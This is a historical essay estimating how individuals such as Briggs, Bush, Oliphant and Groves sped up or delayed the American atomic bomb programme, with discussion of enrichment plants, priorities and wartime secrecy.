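Bush kept Briggs as chairman, on Roosevelt's instructions, and added five scientists. He left foreign-born scientists off the committee in deference to the Army and Navy, although men such as Szilard and Wigner had supplied much of its expertise. By November 1941 there were sixteen uranium projects, totalling about $300,000. *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)* compares this sum with the several million dollars approved by then for the radar laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

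Briggs's committee ran the American work for closer to two years than the three Ord gives, since Bush took the work away from Briggs in December 1941. Briggs was also less complacent than Ord's description of a badly run committee suggests. In the spring of 1941 he asked for an outside review of the whole subject, and Bush got the National Academy of Sciences to appoint a review committee under Arthur Compton, a physicist at the University of Chicago.

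### From the first review to Roosevelt's approval

Compton's group met Briggs's committee on 30 April 1941. In May, Compton's *Report of the Uranium Committee* called for a strongly intensified effort over the next six months, which he noted Briggs had also urged. But the report listed bombs last among the military uses, after radioactive material to scatter over enemy territory, which Compton thought possible no earlier than 1943, and engines for ships and submarines. He assumed that an explosive would have to undergo fission with slow neutrons, and he did not expect bombs before 1945. That date turned out to be right, though he was planning for a war that might last ten years or more.

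Compton also thought it vital to tell the people working on uranium what other researchers had found. This suggests secrecy was already hindering their work.

Bush wanted more on the engineering, so he added two industrial engineers to the group and asked for a second report. It arrived on 11 July and disappointed him. According to Gosling, Bush and his deputy James Conant, the president of Harvard, received a draft of the MAUD report through their London office several days later. On 18 July the National Defense Research Committee approved another $267,000 for uranium.

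Accounts differ on when Bush and Conant ordered a third Academy review to check the British figures. The Department of Energy's *The MAUD Report* says they "immediately went to work", strengthening the uranium committee, with Fermi in charge of theory, and ordering the review. The Smyth Report agrees about the committee but traces the review to September, when Compton and the Berkeley physicist Ernest Lawrence suggested it to Conant. If the Smyth Report's sequence is right, Bush and Conant had the draft for about two months before they ordered the review that confirmed it, and by then Oliphant had met Lawrence or was about to.

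Lee dates Oliphant's flight to America to early August, citing a letter he sent to Thomson from the United States on the 9th, though histories often give late August. His official business was radar, but Thomson had also asked him to find out why the Americans had not responded to the British work. He saw Briggs within days of arriving, and in the letter he complained of Briggs's "mild mania about this secrecy business".

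The story of the safe comes from Oliphant's later recollections. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Mark Oliphant* quotes him as saying that the "inarticulate and unimpressive" Briggs had locked up the reports and not shown them to his own committee. The museum says Oliphant had sent Briggs the MAUD report around March 1941, but the MAUD Committee did not finish its final report until July, so he must have sent earlier papers. The March date probably also explains Ord's statement that Briggs kept the report from American scientists for five months, since March to August is five months.

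Oliphant then went to a uranium committee meeting. Samuel Allison, a Chicago physicist, remembered that Oliphant "said 'bomb' in no uncertain terms" and told the committee to stop working on power plants. He said that the bomb would cost $25 million and that Britain did not have the money or the people to build it.

In late September Oliphant visited Lawrence in Berkeley and went through the British findings in front of Robert Oppenheimer, who had not been told about the bomb project. Oliphant's instructions, which Roff found in the archives, allowed him to share information only with people who were "already 'initiated' and under bond of secrecy". Conant complained to Bush that Oliphant's behaviour did "not help the cause of secrecy!"

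Lawrence took up the case at once. He, Compton and Conant attended the University of Chicago's fiftieth-anniversary celebrations that month and agreed that the programme should go faster. Conant had been the sceptic of the three. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Moving Forward* (2014) quotes him as admitting he had wanted to put uranium "in wraps for the duration of the war". He said that now he had heard plans for a definite weapon, the Americans had to make it first.

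Events then moved quickly:

- **3 October 1941:** Thomson gives Conant the official MAUD report.
- **9 October:** Bush describes the British findings to Roosevelt and Vice-President Henry Wallace. Roosevelt agrees to a larger programme under a new organisation, with money from a special source and full exchange of information with Britain. He limits policy discussions to a group of six, which includes himself.
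- **Autumn:** Two American scientists, Harold Urey and George Pegram, visit Britain. James Chadwick tells them that a bomb is 99% likely to work if someone can produce pure uranium-235.
- **6 November:** Compton submits the third Academy review. It is more cautious than the British report but reaches the same conclusion about uranium-235.
- **27 November:** Bush takes Compton's review to Roosevelt.
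- **Early December:** Just before the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor, the uranium committee hears that Bush is reorganising the work. He gives Conant oversight and makes Compton, Lawrence and Urey heads of research.
- **16 December:** A meeting under Wallace approves the new arrangements. Two days later Lawrence gets $400,000 for electromagnetic enrichment, more than the whole programme had received by November.
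- **19 January 1942:** Roosevelt returns a report to Bush with a handwritten note that begins "V.B. OK".

By the time Roosevelt wrote the note that popular histories often treat as his approval of the bomb, Bush had been acting for months on the approval he gave in October. Reed, in an article about the original note, argues that its month could be read as June, in which case it would refer to the $85 million plan that Bush sent on 17 June 1942 for enrichment plants, a reactor and a heavy-water plant. He does not think the question can be settled, and it hardly matters given the earlier approval. Reed notes that the official historians Richard Hewlett and Oscar Anderson regard 9 October as the fundamental decision. That seems right for the commitment to try, though the money for large plants came only with the June plan.

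### How many months did Oliphant save?

Holden (2018), in *The indiscretion of Mark Oliphant*, suggests that the revival of the American project might be dated from the Berkeley meeting. He finds that Oliphant broke the secrecy rules, but to get the two countries working together faster. The Australian Academy of Science's *How an Australian kick-started the American atomic bomb project* (2018) quotes Holden's view that the meeting was a "risk-managed event" rather than a careless slip. Ord credits Oliphant and Lawrence with bringing about the major American commitment. Szilard said after the war that Congress should create a medal for "meddling foreigners" and give Oliphant the first one.

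The Americans already had the news Oliphant brought, which complicates the case for his influence. John Cockcroft, a member of the MAUD committee, had told American colleagues about its work in the autumn of 1940, and two American physicists had attended some of its meetings. Bush and Conant had the draft report before Oliphant left Britain, and the official version was on its way. Lawrence was already a supporter, having sat on Compton's first review and proposed using plutonium in 1941.

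Conant had been able to read the draft report from London since July, but by his own account it took the September conversations to change his mind. The report was easy to dismiss as someone else's optimism, whereas Lawrence, whom Conant knew, was offering to work on the problem himself. Oliphant's contribution was to get Lawrence to press the case at that moment. There is better evidence for this than for the larger claim that Oliphant told the Americans about the bomb.

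To estimate how much time Oliphant saved, suppose he had kept to his radar work. The low estimate is that he saved none. It assumes that Bush was waiting for the official report, which Thomson would still have delivered on 3 October, and that Bush would still have gone to Roosevelt six days later.

The high estimate, about nine months, assumes that without Lawrence's pressure Conant would have remained sceptical and Bush would have waited for proof that a chain reaction was possible. Compton's first report had scheduled definite evidence from Columbia's graphite experiment for about July 1942. But to wait that long, Bush would have had to ignore the official British report and Pearl Harbor. Compton had also recommended another review of the evidence around November 1941, whether or not anyone visited from Britain.

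A saving of one to three months is therefore more plausible than either extreme.

### How many months did Briggs lose?

The same exercise for Briggs means imagining a more energetic chairman. The low estimate is that Briggs caused no delay. Bush controlled the budget after June 1940, and a keener chairman might not have got much more money from him. The shortage of pure graphite would have held up the reactor in any case. And once Bush had the draft MAUD report, it no longer mattered that Briggs had kept British reports in his safe.

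The high estimate is based on the sixteen months the British took to get from the Frisch–Peierls memorandum to the MAUD report. If the Uranium Committee had asked about pure uranium-235 at its first meeting in October 1939 and worked at the same pace, it would have had its answer in February 1941, eight months before Bush went to Roosevelt. American laboratories were better supplied and were not being bombed, so they might have been faster. But the estimate also assumes that Roosevelt would have acted on the answer while the country was at peace, which is far from certain.

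The papers in the safe suggest a delay somewhere in between, of three to five months. If Briggs had circulated them in March 1941, Compton's group could have read them before its April meeting and might not have assumed that a bomb needed slow neutrons. The Americans could then have checked the British idea in the summer instead of the autumn.

| Person | Effect on the date of the decision | Main assumption |
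|---|---|---|
| Oliphant, low | none | The official British report would have moved Bush anyway |
| Oliphant, high | 9 months sooner | Bush would have waited for the graphite experiment |
| Oliphant, most plausible | 1–3 months sooner | The November review or Pearl Harbor would have done the same job |
| Briggs, low | none | Bush and the supply of graphite set the pace |
| Briggs, high | 8 months later | A better committee could have matched the British, starting in October 1939 |
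| Briggs, most plausible | 3–5 months later | Compton's first review could have used the British papers |

These numbers overlap, because Oliphant was making up for a failure of communication that was partly Briggs's fault. A better chairman would have left Oliphant much less to do.

These estimates also apply only to the timing of the decision. A month's delay in the decision probably delayed the first weapon by somewhat less than a month, because Columbia's work on graphite and Berkeley's on plutonium continued throughout 1941. An earlier decision would also have helped the uranium route more than the plutonium route, because plutonium had only recently been discovered.

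### Was Bush an obstacle or the founder?

Ord names Bush and Briggs as "very influential in blocking acceleration" of the American programme, but other writers credit Bush with getting it going. Blank (2023) says in *Before there was Oppenheimer there was Vannevar Bush* that Bush and Conant ran the bomb programme from mid-1940 to mid-1942 and laid the groundwork for the Manhattan Project. The Department of Energy calls Bush a "forceful advocate" with direct access to Roosevelt.

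There is a fair amount of evidence for Ord's charge. Bush had authority over uranium research for more than a year before he pushed it, and he gave radar far more money. He had the British draft for almost three months before he went to the president. He also did not show the British report to Compton's reviewers, even for the third review. Briggs has taken the blame for keeping British findings from American scientists, but Bush and Conant did it too. They had a better excuse, since the case was stronger if the two groups reached the same answer independently. But as a result, the Americans spent part of the autumn repeating calculations the British had already done.

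Caution was sensible until July 1941. Bush had a limited number of physicists, and radar, which also needed them, was already useful in the war. His own reviewers told him not to expect bombs before 1945 and ranked two other uses of uranium ahead of them. If the British had been wrong about fast neutrons, the United States would have spent the money on a weapon that could not work.

Bush's record is much better after July 1941. He had already persuaded Roosevelt to create the Office of Scientific Research and Development, which, unlike the older committee, could develop an invention beyond laboratory research. He obtained Roosevelt's agreement within a week of the official British report and reorganised the programme before Pearl Harbor. He also appointed research heads who wanted a bomb, without waiting for Roosevelt to return Compton's review.

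If Bush had not held his job, the natural substitute would have been Conant, who took over the research committee from him in 1941 and had wanted to shelve uranium work until after the war. With Conant in charge, the Americans might well have started later. Bush probably delayed the programme somewhat before July 1941, and perhaps by another two or three months between July and October. But that autumn he advanced it, using his standing with Roosevelt to turn a scientific argument into a national programme in a single meeting.

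### Did the Americans need the British?

If the British pushed the Americans into a decision, Britain contributed more to the bomb than its small contingent at Los Alamos suggests. Leslie Groves, who took over the project in 1942, judged Britain's contribution differently at different times. In August 1945 he thanked the British scientists for their "great contributions". But the official history of the Manhattan Project called Britain's contribution "in no sense vital" and its technical and engineering help "practically nil". In his memoirs Groves called British assistance "helpful but not vital", but also wrote that without "active and continuing British interest" there would probably have been no bomb to drop on Hiroshima.

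Ord thinks the two statements in Groves's memoirs appear to contradict each other. They may be consistent if the first is about technical assistance and the second is about starting the programme and keeping it going. An outsider who does very little of the work on a project can still be the reason it began on time.

Politics probably also affected what American officials said. Roff argues that the United States played down British help because it wanted a monopoly on the weapon after the war, and in January 1946 Groves publicly declined to say what part Britain and Canada had played. The Smyth Report, however, has a section on information from the British and credits Oliphant with stimulating discussion in the summer of 1941, so Lee overstates when she writes that Britain was invisible in the report.

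Britain's technical help was useful but limited. About 30 scientists from Britain worked at Los Alamos, and nearly a third of those who stayed long term led research groups. Frisch ran an experiment that helped determine how much enriched uranium the bomb needed, and William Penney worked on blast effects. Lee concludes that the Americans would have beaten Germany to a bomb without Britain, but she is less sure that they would have had one by August 1945. Ord thinks it very unlikely that they would have built one during the war without the British programme.

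Ord's view depends more on the push in 1941 than on Los Alamos. Without the Frisch–Peierls memorandum and the MAUD report, the Americans would have had to discover the fast-neutron bomb for themselves. They had the data from 1939, and by 1941 Fermi was talking about such a bomb, so this might not have taken long. But their official reviewers were still assuming slow neutrons in May 1941, and Conant wanted to drop the subject. Six months to a year seems a reasonable estimate of the delay without the British programme as a whole, but too high an estimate for the loss of Oliphant's visit alone. A delay that long would probably have meant that the bomb came after the war ended, unless the war had lasted longer without it.

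Churchill made much less of this influence than he could have. On 11 October 1941, two days after meeting Bush, Roosevelt wrote to Churchill suggesting that they coordinate the work or even run it jointly. Churchill took two months to send a cool reply. By June 1942, when he proposed pooling everything on equal terms, the Americans had overtaken the British and no longer needed an equal partner. Lee counts Churchill's handling of the offer among his graver mistakes in dealing with the United States. Britain lost its say in the project as a result, and British scientists did not rejoin the work in earnest until Churchill and Roosevelt reached a new agreement at Quebec in August 1943.

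## Leslie Groves and the building of the factories, 1942–1945

By the summer of 1942 the United States had decided to make an atomic bomb, and the Army had to build the factories. Colonel James Marshall of the Corps of Engineers ran the work for the first three months. Leslie Groves took over on 17 September, and within about ten days the project had a large supply of uranium ore, a site in Tennessee and a stronger claim on scarce materials. Other people had already done much of the work on all three, although Groves's reputation for getting the project moving rests partly on those days. He probably saved more time afterwards, by building plants before anyone knew whether they would work.

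### Three months under Marshall

Marshall was running about $250 million of construction from Syracuse, New York, when the Army called him to Washington in June. In the Nuclear Museum's *Colonel James C. Marshall's Interview*, recorded in 1965, he said he had never heard of atomic fission when he read Bush's plan for the bomb. Bush proposed to try four methods of making fissile material, going straight from the laboratory to full-size plants, for about $90 million in all. Marshall had just been working on a single TNT factory whose cost had risen from $78 million to $128 million, and he decided that the scientists "were crazy". He was right about the cost, since by his account the project had committed almost $2 billion when he left it fourteen months later.

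Lack of money did not delay Marshall. In his first days he collected a $15 million cheque to keep the university research going, from a general under orders not to ask what the money was for. He had more trouble with the scientists, who wanted quick decisions that he thought premature. Gosling points out that nobody yet had the job of settling disagreements between the Army and the scientists' committee.

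By September Bush had lost patience, and he and the Army agreed to put another officer over Marshall. Bush hoped for Wilhelm Styer, a senior supply general who already knew about the project, but got Groves, who had overseen the building of the Pentagon and had been helping Marshall from Washington since the summer. Bush thought Groves lacked the rank and tact for the job, and wrote, "I fear we are in the soup!", according to Sciencemadness' *Groves takes command*.

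Comparing Groves only with Marshall therefore exaggerates Groves's importance. Bush had already won the argument for a change, so if Groves had been unavailable, the Army would probably have sent another general, and Bush would have pressed that general just as hard.

### Priority, ore and land

OSTI, the US Energy Department's scientific information office, credits Groves with getting the project a higher priority and its Tennessee site within two days. The priority took slightly longer and was more limited than this account suggests.

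American manufacturers filled war orders by priority rating, from AA-1 down to AA-4, with AAA for emergencies. In July 1942 the project received AA-3, the same rating as the TNT factory. Lucius Clay, the Army officer who controlled the ratings, reserved the higher ones for essential weapons. He was an old friend of Marshall's, but he doubted that the bomb would work and told Marshall that the Army needed the metal for ration tins. He offered, however, to consider AAA for particular items on request.

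On 19 September Groves asked Donald Nelson, the chairman of the War Production Board, to sign a letter giving Groves the power to issue AAA ratings himself. Nelson refused until Groves said he would take the matter to Roosevelt. A history from Y-12, the electromagnetic enrichment plant at Oak Ridge, calls this a bluff, but Groves had reason to expect Roosevelt's support. According to the Army's account of the priorities programme, Manhattan District (1947), Roosevelt had approved a report in June that recommended the highest priority for the most promising plants once their designs were far enough along. He gave a similar order in December.

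The formal authority to use AAA ratings arrived on 26 September, but it covered only items that Groves could not otherwise get in time. The project's general rating stayed at AA-3 until March 1943 and did not reach AA-1 until July 1944. AAA orders came to a little over $77 million, or about 4% of what the project spent, but they went to the bottlenecks. Early in 1943, for example, the project needed $5 million of equipment from General Electric, and 80% of the company's existing orders had a better rating than AA-3. Groves's office used an AAA rating to put the project's order ahead of the others.

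Bush or Styer could have made the same threat to Nelson, because Roosevelt's support gave it weight. Another general might have needed one to three months to get the same powers. Since construction of the main plants did not begin until early 1943, some of that delay would probably not have slowed the project.

Groves had even less to do with the timing of the ore purchase. In 1940 Edgar Sengier, the head of the Belgian mining company Union Minière, ordered a large stock of rich uranium ore shipped from the Congo to New York, where about 1,200 tons of it sat in a warehouse on Staten Island. The National Park Service recounts that Sengier tried and failed to interest the American government in it. Shortly after Pearl Harbor, a State Department official came to him for cobalt and ignored his suggestion that the government should want the uranium.

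In August 1942, the Canadian company Eldorado tried to import 500 tons of the ore. The Department of Energy says the scientists' committee alerted the Army, which arranged export controls. On 18 September, the day after Groves's appointment, Marshall's deputy Kenneth Nichols met Sengier and reached a verbal agreement that gave the government first claim on the ore. The contract that followed was for 4,200 tons, according to the Nuclear Museum.

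Nichols would very likely have made this deal under any commander. A short wait would not have delayed the bomb. According to the Nuclear Museum, the project already had enough ore to meet a projected need of 150 tons through mid-1944. That projection was probably too low, because it was made before the full-size plutonium works were designed, but the project could still have waited until October or November to buy. The main danger was that another buyer would take the ore, but that buyer was in Canada, an ally whose mines also supplied the Manhattan Project.

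The choice of site is better evidence of Groves's influence. Tennessee was already a strong candidate in June, according to a timeline from the American Institute of Physics, and Marshall toured the area at the beginning of July. Conant and Styer wanted to buy at once, but Marshall wanted to see the results of the reactor experiments first and said he "wasn't going to be stampeded into buying any site". His concerns were sensible. The scientists told him that the plants had to stand four miles apart, then changed this to nine, and they disagreed about how much land they needed. He also doubted that the local electricity supply was reliable enough.

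Groves signed the order to buy the land on his second full day, 19 September, and contractors were moving in by mid-November. Some of Marshall's doubts proved justified, because the plutonium works went to Washington State and the gaseous-diffusion plant needed its own power station. But the Tennessee land cost only about $2.6 million, less than two days of the project's average spending, so it made little sense to risk months of delay to avoid wasting that money. The purchase was much harder on the people who lived there. About 1,000 families lost property, and some had two weeks to leave farms that their families had worked for generations.

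If Marshall had waited for the first reactor, he would have bought the land in December at the earliest, two and a half months after Groves did. He might have waited longer, since he later said the reactor was so small that it "didn't encourage me much". Another general would probably have bought the land within weeks, given how hard Conant and Styer were pressing.

### Building before the research was finished

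Groves told an interviewer for Voices of the Manhattan Project that when he took the job, he thought the scientists were close to the point where engineers could start on blueprints. They were far from it. No reactor had yet run, and no enrichment method was ready for a factory, although electromagnetic separation was the closest.

Isegoria's *He very often managed to ignore complexity* (2025) excerpts an introduction to Groves's memoirs by Edward Teller, who worked at Los Alamos. Teller says that Groves had serious doubts about whether the project was feasible and never entirely lost them, but appeared totally confident when he persuaded the leaders of DuPont, the chemical company, to take part. Marshall also thought the project might fail. He expected it to leave behind "a lot of unused big concrete monuments" and preferred not to have his name on them, whereas Groves was willing to order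 construction despite his doubts.

Groves inherited the policy of trying several methods at once. The scientists' committee had recommended pursuing five before the Army took over, and Bush, Conant and Styer had agreed. Trying several methods made it more likely that at least one would work in time. For example, if three methods each had an even chance and succeeded or failed independently, the chance that all three would fail would be only one in eight. The actual benefit was smaller because the real methods needed many of the same engineers and metals, so they were not fully independent. Groves had to keep several methods going once each needed a factory. The gaseous-diffusion plant alone, including a later extension, cost about $480 million. He also had to drop methods that fell behind, such as the centrifuge, and he added thermal diffusion late in the war.

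Building early saved time but was risky. In December 1942 the Army hired the engineering company M. W. Kellogg to design and build the gaseous-diffusion plant, known as K-25, without requiring a guarantee that it could do so. The plant needed thousands of pumps of a kind nobody had made. Ingersoll Rand gave up on them and two other companies refused the work. Groves and Kellogg's Percival Keith then persuaded Allis-Chalmers to build a pump factory while the design was still uncertain.

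The Manhattan District history says that planning, design, purchasing and construction often went on at the same time. As a result, the project could not predict how much steel, copper and aluminium it would need. It kept making emergency requests for some materials and returning surpluses of others at the end of the quarter. This was wasteful, but it meant that builders did not have to wait for the research to be complete.

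Groves relied on large companies for much of the skill this required. DuPont built and ran the plutonium works for its costs plus a fee of one dollar. Kellogg set up a subsidiary, Kellex, for K-25, and Union Carbide operated the plant. Chrysler made the large tanks that held the uranium gas. The gas would have corroded ordinary steel, and tanks of solid nickel would have used up the national supply. Scientists at Columbia had failed to plate such large objects with nickel, but a Chrysler engineer, Carl Heussner, found a way to do it with a thousandth of the metal that solid tanks would have needed.

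Groves obviously deserves credit for recruiting companies that could solve such problems, but the credit for solving them belongs to people like Heussner.

### The barrier decision

K-25 was the riskiest of these factories. Its barriers needed microscopic holes, and the speeds at which the two kinds of uranium gas molecule pass through them depend on the square root of their masses, 349 and 352 units:

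ratio of speeds = √(352 / 349) ≈ 1.004

Each pass therefore enriches the gas by less than half a percent, relative to what went in. Early tests at Columbia suggested that a plant would need about 4,600 stages to reach 90% uranium-235. The barrier in every stage had to survive a very corrosive gas under pressure without clogging, and in the summer of 1943 nobody had one good enough.

The leading candidate for the barrier came from the chemist Edward Adler and Edward Norris, an interior decorator who had developed a fine metal mesh for a paint sprayer, but it was brittle. On 13 August Groves told the committee that supervised the project that K-25 probably could not enrich uranium beyond 50%. He decided to use it for partial enrichment and to finish the enrichment in the electromagnetic plant, Y-12. Harold Urey, who ran the Columbia laboratory, prepared to mass-produce the Norris–Adler barrier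 despite its faults.

That autumn Clarence Johnson, an engineer at Kellogg, made a better barrier by combining Columbia's improvements with a different type that a Union Carbide subsidiary had developed, but it still fell short of what the plant needed. Keith proposed switching to it on 20 October. Urey objected that this would destroy morale in his laboratory. On 3 November Groves postponed the choice by ordering work on both barriers, and called in a team of British diffusion experts.

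The British thought the new barrier might well be better, but they doubted Keith's timetable. He wanted to build a barrier factory in four months, make all the barriers in another four, and have K-25 running within twelve. They said this "would be something of a miraculous achievement". Groves chose the new barrier anyway on 16 January 1944.

At first only 5% of the samples were acceptable, but by April 45% were. Meanwhile, cranes began lifting the plant's steel frame three days after Groves's decision, and the first section was ready for test runs on 17 April, before there were any barriers to put in it.

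Kellex's schedules give some idea of what the gamble cost:

| Uranium-235 in K-25's product | Target set in August 1943 | Target set in August 1944 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9% | – | 1 January 1945 |
| 5% | 1 June 1945 | 10 June 1945 |
| 15% | 1 July 1945 | 1 August 1945 |
| 23% | – | 13 September 1945 |
| 36% | 23 August 1945 | As soon as possible after 13 September |

The targets up to 15% had therefore slipped by between nine days and about a month, and the highest target by somewhat more. That was a short delay for replacing the most important part of the plant, though the first schedule may never have been realistic with the old barrier.

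The decision was also less reckless than it looks. Groves had already lowered the enrichment that K-25 had to reach, and the plant's sections could operate separately, so it could start before it was complete. If the new barrier had performed poorly, K-25 might still have produced enriched uranium that Y-12 could use.

Groves saved more time by starting construction early. Work began on K-25's power station in June 1943 and on the main site in October. If he had waited until April 1944, when good barrier material was being produced, work would have started ten months later on the power station and six months later on the main site. The plant's completion might have slipped by less, because barrier production was also delaying it, but a delay of several months seems likely.

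Still, the time saved was on the uranium route. Without K-25, Y-12 would have received less enriched material and the Hiroshima bomb would have come later. The plutonium test would have taken place on the same day, unless Groves had moved people and materials from one route to the other.

### What secrecy cost

Groves insisted on compartmentalization, which meant telling people only what they needed to know for their own work. Szilard and many other scientists complained that it wasted time, because one group could spend weeks on a problem that another had already solved.

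The project was already secretive before Groves joined it, as Compton's plea in 1941 for more sharing of results shows. Other scientists thought security was too loose. Gregory Breit, who had organised the censorship of physics journals, resigned from the bomb work in May 1942 for that reason. Marshall remembered that when he and Groves checked the room after meetings in Chicago, they usually found a briefcase or two of secret papers the scientists had left behind.

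Groves's stricter rules on sharing results may have delayed the barrier. Groups at Columbia, Bell Telephone Laboratories, the City College of New York and Union Carbide's subsidiary all worked on it. The subsidiary's researchers joined after hearing about Bell's failures, because they could see that Bell was not using the latest techniques. Johnson then succeeded because he knew what two of the groups had done. If all the groups had shared results from the beginning of 1943, somebody might have found his combination months earlier. But companies also keep secrets from one another in peacetime, so Groves's rules may explain only part of the delay.

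The historian Stanley Goldberg defended Groves on broader grounds in *Groves and the Scientists* (1995), arguing that the general understood the scientists' contributions to be crucial, but only one of many critical components of the project. This is a good answer to some of the complaints, because repeating someone else's calculation delays the bomb only if work on a factory or a weapon design has to wait for the result. It is a weaker answer in the case of the barrier, because the factory did have to wait.

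Groves did make exceptions. One of Teller's jobs at Los Alamos was to check that enriched uranium could not start an accidental chain reaction inside the diffusion plant, so he had to know about both bombs and factories. After an explosion at a plant on the East Coast, Groves summoned him to Washington and questioned him for more than two hours about what might go wrong.

Secrecy also slowed some of the purchasing. The War Production Board normally wanted a detailed justification for every AAA order, which the project could not give without revealing what it was doing. The two sides eventually agreed that a single liaison officer in Washington could issue the ratings and report each one within 24 hours. But secrecy also spared Groves many arguments. The Army's chief engineer handed over hundreds of millions of dollars from his construction budget without knowing what the money was for.

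Overall, compartmentalization may have cost the uranium route a few months. There is less reason to think that it delayed the first explosion.

### Could another officer have done it?

The strongest endorsement of Groves comes from James Chadwick, who led the British scientists on the project. Teller dined with Chadwick in Cambridge after the war and made an unflattering remark about Groves. Chadwick, who had hardly spoken all evening, insisted repeatedly that the bomb project would never have succeeded without Groves. He said that Groves had understood its importance better than some of the leading American scientists. When Teller objected that Groves disliked the British, Chadwick said it made no difference.

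Chadwick had worked on the project and had no obvious reason to flatter Groves. But the story comes from Teller, who told it many years later while arguing that scientists and soldiers should work more closely together. Teller also suspected that Chadwick already knew that evening about the first Soviet test. If so, Chadwick may have been thinking about future bomb development as well as the wartime project.

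Robert Norris reaches a similar verdict in his biography *Racing for the Bomb*, whose subtitle calls Groves "the Manhattan Project's Indispensable Man". The historian of science Peder Anker goes further in *General Groves invented the Atomic Bomb, not Oppenheimer* (July 2025). He argues that the government promoted Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, as the bomb's inventor for propaganda purposes, and that the credit should go to Groves, who was in charge.

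Anker points out that Roger Williams, a DuPont manager, earned $26,400 a year, while Oppenheimer earned only $10,000. The salaries are poor evidence of who mattered more, because a large chemical company would be expected to pay more than a university. Anker also wrongly puts Williams in charge of Kellex, which belonged to Kellogg. His general point about the factories is sound, and the project's spending supports it. But his comparison of Groves with Oppenheimer doesn't show whether another general could have done Groves's job.

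Marshall's opinion is more useful on that question, because he had tried to do the job himself and had little reason to praise the man who overshadowed him. He gave Groves "full credit" and thought Groves could refuse the scientists without stirring them up as much as Marshall did. He said of Groves's bluntness that "he could get away with it and I couldn't". He also remembered that Groves could work for twenty-four hours at a stretch.

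However, Groves had advantages that any general in his position would have had. Roosevelt had approved the project and Bush had organised it before he arrived. The money came from an Army construction budget that Marshall put at about $8 billion, so the Corps of Engineers had other officers who were used to running enormous projects. Marshall could also improvise. When the electromagnetic plant needed more copper than the country could spare from making shells, he looked into using silver and sent an officer to ask the Treasury for it. The project eventually borrowed about 14,700 tons of silver, worth about $250 million.

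Groves also had capable subordinates. Nichols took over from Marshall as district engineer in August 1943. Early in 1944 Los Alamos urgently needed seventy machine tools, and manufacturers quoted delivery times of four to six months. The project's Washington office learned that the Navy was cancelling aircraft contracts at a Long Island factory. It stationed an officer there to stop anyone else from taking the tools, had Army trucks waiting, and got all seventy.

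Chadwick's claim that the project would have failed without Groves is hard to accept, because the project had the President's backing, several routes to a bomb and more than one possible manager. If the Army had instead chosen another energetic manager in September 1942, with Bush pushing for speed, the project might have taken one to three months longer to get the land, the priority and the contractors.

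A cautious replacement would have lost much more time. Marshall's wish to see results before committing was reasonable for almost any other construction job, and many good engineers would have shared it. If such caution had delayed both the uranium and the plutonium works by six months, the first test would have slipped to early 1946.

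## Three engineering decisions and the time they gained or lost

Most engineers on the Manhattan Project could affect only one route to a bomb. How much time their choices saved or lost depended on how much uranium or plutonium a bomb needed and how fast the factories were producing it. The production figures stayed secret long after the war because anyone who had them could estimate the size of the American stockpile. Wellerstein (2025), in *Manhattan Project fissile material inventories*, pieced them together from partly declassified records. With his figures, we can roughly date the effects of thermal diffusion, an enrichment method the Army ignored until 1944, and of the spare fuel channels in the Hanford reactors. The effect of the third decision, to abandon the centrifuge, is much harder to date.

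### Turning kilograms into days

The uranium figures come from a top-secret appendix to the Army's history of the project. They show how much uranium-235 the electromagnetic plant Y-12, the last stage of enrichment, had shipped to Los Alamos by various dates. Wellerstein converted these figures into total weights of enriched uranium, which include the remaining uranium-238. The Hiroshima bomb contained 64 kilograms of enriched uranium.

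| Date in 1945 | Total shipped (kg) | Average since previous date (grams a day) |
|---|---|---|
| 22 April | 38.7 | – |
| 20 May | 44.6 | 212 |
| 17 July | 64.3 | 340 |
| 12 August | 80.8 | 632 |
| 9 September | 104.4 | 842 |

By 17 July, Y-12 had shipped almost exactly enough for one bomb. Suppose that every shipment up to then, and afterwards, had been 10% smaller. Los Alamos would have received its 64 kilograms on the day when the actual total reached 64 / 0.9, or 71.1 kilograms. That was 6.8 kilograms more than the total on 17 July, and shipments were then averaging 632 grams a day:

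delay = (71.1 − 64.3) / 0.632 ≈ 11 days

The same method gives the delay for other shortfalls:

| Shortfall throughout | Delay to the first 64 kg |
|---|---|
| 5% | 5 days |
| 10% | 11 days |
| 20% | 25 days |
| 50% | 74 days |

The delays are short because output was rising quickly. At its production rate in the four weeks before 20 May, Y-12 would have needed a month to produce 6.8 kilograms. By late July, it would have needed a week and a half.

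These results are accurate to within a few days at best. Wellerstein is unsure, for example, whether the enrichment levels in the appendix describe the latest batch or the average of everything shipped, though he expects the two to be close. The method also assumes that everything else the bomb needed was ready before the uranium.

### Thermal diffusion

Philip Abelson, who had helped discover neptunium, started looking for a way to enrich uranium in 1940. He said in *Philip Abelson's Interview* (Voices of the Manhattan Project) that he chose liquid thermal diffusion because it looked simple and might handle fairly large amounts. He put a liquid uranium compound in the narrow gap between two upright pipes, one inside the other. Steam heated the inner pipe and water cooled the outer one. The lighter molecules tended to collect near the hot wall and rise, while the heavier ones sank along the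 cold wall, so the liquid at the top slowly became richer in uranium-235.

The Navy wanted nuclear-powered submarines and recruited Abelson in 1941, according to the Nuclear Museum. By July 1942 one of his columns was achieving 21% separation, compared with less than half a percent for each pass through a gaseous-diffusion barrier. But the columns took a very long time to reach full enrichment.

Members of the scientists' committee that advised on the bomb visited Abelson's pilot plant in January 1943. They calculated that a plant producing a kilogram a day of 90% uranium-235 by thermal diffusion alone would need 21,800 columns. It would take 18 months to build and would then have to run for 600 days before it reached its planned enrichment. It could not deliver anything before 1946, by which time it would have cost about $75 million. Eger Murphree, a committee member, suggested using thermal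 diffusion only for the first part of the enrichment, in place of the lower stages of the gaseous-diffusion plant, but the committee decided against it.

Rivalry between the services made it harder to revisit that decision. In March 1942, on Bush's advice, Roosevelt had ordered the Navy to be kept out of the bomb project. Bush also got on badly with the admiral who ran Abelson's laboratory. Groves had visited the laboratory in September 1942 and thought its staff lacked urgency. In October 1943 he turned down the laboratory's request for more of the uranium compound, and the Army gave way only after someone pointed out that the Navy had developed the process for making it.

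But the committee had good technical reasons to reject thermal diffusion as a complete method. Its mistake was to reject Murphree's suggestion as well. That had more to do with how everyone compared enrichment methods than with the Navy. They treated the methods as competitors, each of which had to enrich natural uranium all the way to bomb grade.

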